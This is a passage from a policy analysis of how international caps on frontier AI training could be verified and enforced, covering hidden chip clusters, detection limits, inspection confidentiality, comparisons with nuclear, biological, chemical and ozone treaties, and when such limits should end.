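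Rewards could make each person more likely to report a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in an authoritarian state would need protection more than money, and the MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

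Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and spies. Arms-control treaties since the 1970s have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without revealing how it got it, and third countries would then have to take its word.

#### Which parts do not exist yet

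An agreement signed tomorrow could use inspectors, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers and satellites. It could not yet rely on chips that securely measure their own computation, mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules, or checks that confirm compliance without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the main international proposals depend on these missing tools. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

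Until a device can show that a data centre is obeying the cap, the proposed stopgap is for inspectors to live on site or for the owner to switch the chips off. This is technically convincing but politically difficult, because it requires a lot of trust before the two sides have much experience of working together.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

Suppose a state signs the MIRI draft but hides 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, together they perform 4×10^17. They would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If better algorithms could produce an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the project would take about 10 days.

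A 10-day run leaves very little time to react. Under the draft, a suspicious government can ask for an explanation, which the other side must give within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. The process can take six days, plus however long the council deliberates. Before counting that deliberation, a government that became suspicious on the first day would have four days left, compared with about three weeks for a 29-day run.

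The council may also never order the inspection, because its first members, the United States and China, must both consent, and either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement would be better with that rule.

#### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which an enforcement method stops working. They distinguish three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips enter the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computation. Monitoring works chip by chip, and a handful of factories make all the advanced chips, but finding hidden chips requires distinguishing one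 building from millions of others.

Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and none below. The detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state that disguised its data centre could hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

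The table combines their estimates with the calculation above, for both the lowest and the highest proposed cap.

| Hidden chips | How visible the site is | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a container | 289 days | About 790 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable unless disguised | 3 days | 8 years |
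| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 7 hours | 289 days |

MIRI's cap is therefore too low for satellites to enforce, since they would probably miss a group of 1,000 chips, which could exceed the cap in a month. A cap of 10^27 is much easier to enforce, because exceeding it within a year takes about 79,000 chips, but any increase in the cap also permits larger training runs. At 10^27, runs could be a thousand times larger than under MIRI's cap, and one of them might produce a dangerous model.

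Under a low cap, finding hidden chips depends mostly on sales records and people. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters like the one in the example. Nobody has shown that these chips are hidden, so the figure only indicates how many chips a cheat could hide.

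#### How fast the breaking point approaches

Every cap weakens as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. In a little over six years, an ability that now takes 10^27 operations would take 10^24, bringing it within reach of the hidden cluster.

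The estimate covers a period when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share of it, so the current rate could well be faster. The drop from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would take one year at a tenfold annual rate and more than three years at a twofold rate. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer architecture behind today's language models brought about two years' worth of progress at once. However, Scher cites work showing that several of the most important improvements give different benefits at small and large scales, so a small hidden cluster might not get the full saving.

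This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, from reviewing companies' code to undercover operations, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its current level. If research fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the drop from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would take about 21 years instead of two. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas and AI systems could do some of the work.

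Research is also far easier to hide than training. About half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, so the later stages are easier to detect. A ban on research would also mean punishing people for publishing mathematics, which many democracies would refuse to do on present evidence.

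### Whether software can be inspected

A cap applies mainly to chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. Inspectors need to know how much computation the chips did, and they can compare the declared jobs with the total the chips could have done. This avoids much of the problem critics raise about software, which nobody can inspect as they would a missile because anyone can copy it in seconds and hide it on a disk.

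The comparison has to be precise. The hidden run in the example used 1,000 chips for 29 days, or 29,000 chip-days. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days a month, so an operator could hide the same run there if the inspectors' figures were off by 10%. With 100,000 chips, an error of 1% would be enough. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A single run at MIRI's cap is smaller than that.

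The objection is much stronger once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors can't find every copy of a published model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training is therefore the best stage to control, and a treaty signed after the release of a dangerous open-weight model would have to deal with that model by other means, such as better defences.

### Whether inspections would expose secrets

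Companies and armies have good reason to fear inspectors. A stolen copy of a model's weights could give a rival the results of a billion-dollar training run, and a foreign inspector in a military data centre might also learn secrets unrelated to AI.

The best approach is to let inspectors ask questions about the data without seeing it. Baker and colleagues describe a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides guard. The company's model goes in, the inspectors' test runs on it, and only the result comes out. A pass or fail is a single bit of information, whereas a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each contains eight trillion bits. Repeated tests would reveal more, but they could not reveal the whole model. Nobody has yet built such a cluster that both the United States and China would trust.

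Rivals have accepted serious intrusions before. Under their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspectors outside a missile factory could weigh and sometimes X-ray the trucks that left it but could not go inside.

The MIRI draft handles confidentiality badly. It bars inspectors from removing data from a training site, but requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. That seems to include the training code that companies have to submit. American and Chinese companies would both be right to object. Sending the governments only the results of the checks could solve much of the problem.

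Verification can also threaten people who have no secrets to steal. Scher's list includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, and monitoring software on researchers' computers. A government could easily use these tools against critics, so an agreement would need to limit their use to a small number of people and give those people a way to complain.

### How well four earlier treaties worked

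#### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although alliances and cost also held the number down.

Two parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed how its inspection system can fail. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that plutonium samples didn't match the country's declaration. North Korea blocked further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb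 in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make and needed for the dangerous product. But millions of chips are already in ordinary commercial use, and a finished AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. The computation needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

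#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no international body had the right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose defence and company secrets, much as critics of AI inspections do now. Without inspections, accusations of cheating remain unresolved. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, that Russia accuses the United States,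 and that no party has ever left the convention. A treaty can therefore keep all its members even when no one can check whether they comply.

A dangerous open-weight model is like a pathogen in that a small group can copy it, hide it and use it with ordinary equipment. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspections should work better for training than for pathogens.

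#### Chemical weapons

In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks. Any party may demand a challenge inspection of another, but Scher points out that none ever has. Governments may fear that the inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. An AI agreement could avoid some of this reluctance by making surprise visits routine, so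 that a visit did not amount to an accusation.

The chemical industry is probably the closest comparison for AI inspections. Private companies do most of the work, the same materials have good and bad uses, and inspectors have learned to check plants without taking trade secrets. But a chip that has finished a forbidden job looks like any other chip, whereas chemicals leave traces that a laboratory can identify. No army has lost interest in AI either, while most had lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s.

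#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four. Its parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it controls, and every UN member has joined. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, poorer countries had extra time, and states that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

Scientists also caught a major violation in 2018, when they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the violation without permission to visit a factory because the gas had spread through the atmosphere.

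Nothing similar would reveal a secret training run, which is the most important difference from AI. Industry had also developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, so people could keep their refrigerators, but a company told to stop training a frontier model has no equally profitable substitute. The supply chains are similar, since a few firms made most of the chemicals and a few now make the chips.

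### When the limits should end

A cap that made sense when nobody knew how to control advanced AI would be a mistake if researchers learned how. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies how to tell when its goal has been met and its limits can end. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

He considers several possible tests. A council of experts could decide that development had become safe, but governments might not accept its judgement on something so important. Testers could spend a fixed time trying to make a model produce harmful output. In one such exercise, none of the first testers succeeded on all ten test cases, but several participants in an open challenge did so within five days. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but good behaviour by today's models would be weak evidence of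 how stronger ones would behave, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends starting with the limits and settling the conditions for lifting them later, because no test is good enough yet. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed term makes it easier for a doubtful government to join, but Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

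Finke would let a state withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, while MIRI wants twelve. Finke wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly builds a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months. MIRI worries more about a member that leaves in order to race, so it would also make that member give up or disable its chips. A government determined to race would hardly comply voluntarily, but its refusal would at least warn the others months before it was free to start.

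The two plans also differ in what happens if the parties disagree. Finke's cap ends unless they agree to extend it, so a state that wants to resume the race only has to refuse. MIRI's cap stays in place until the United States and China both agree to lift it, so either could hold the other to it unless the other left the agreement.
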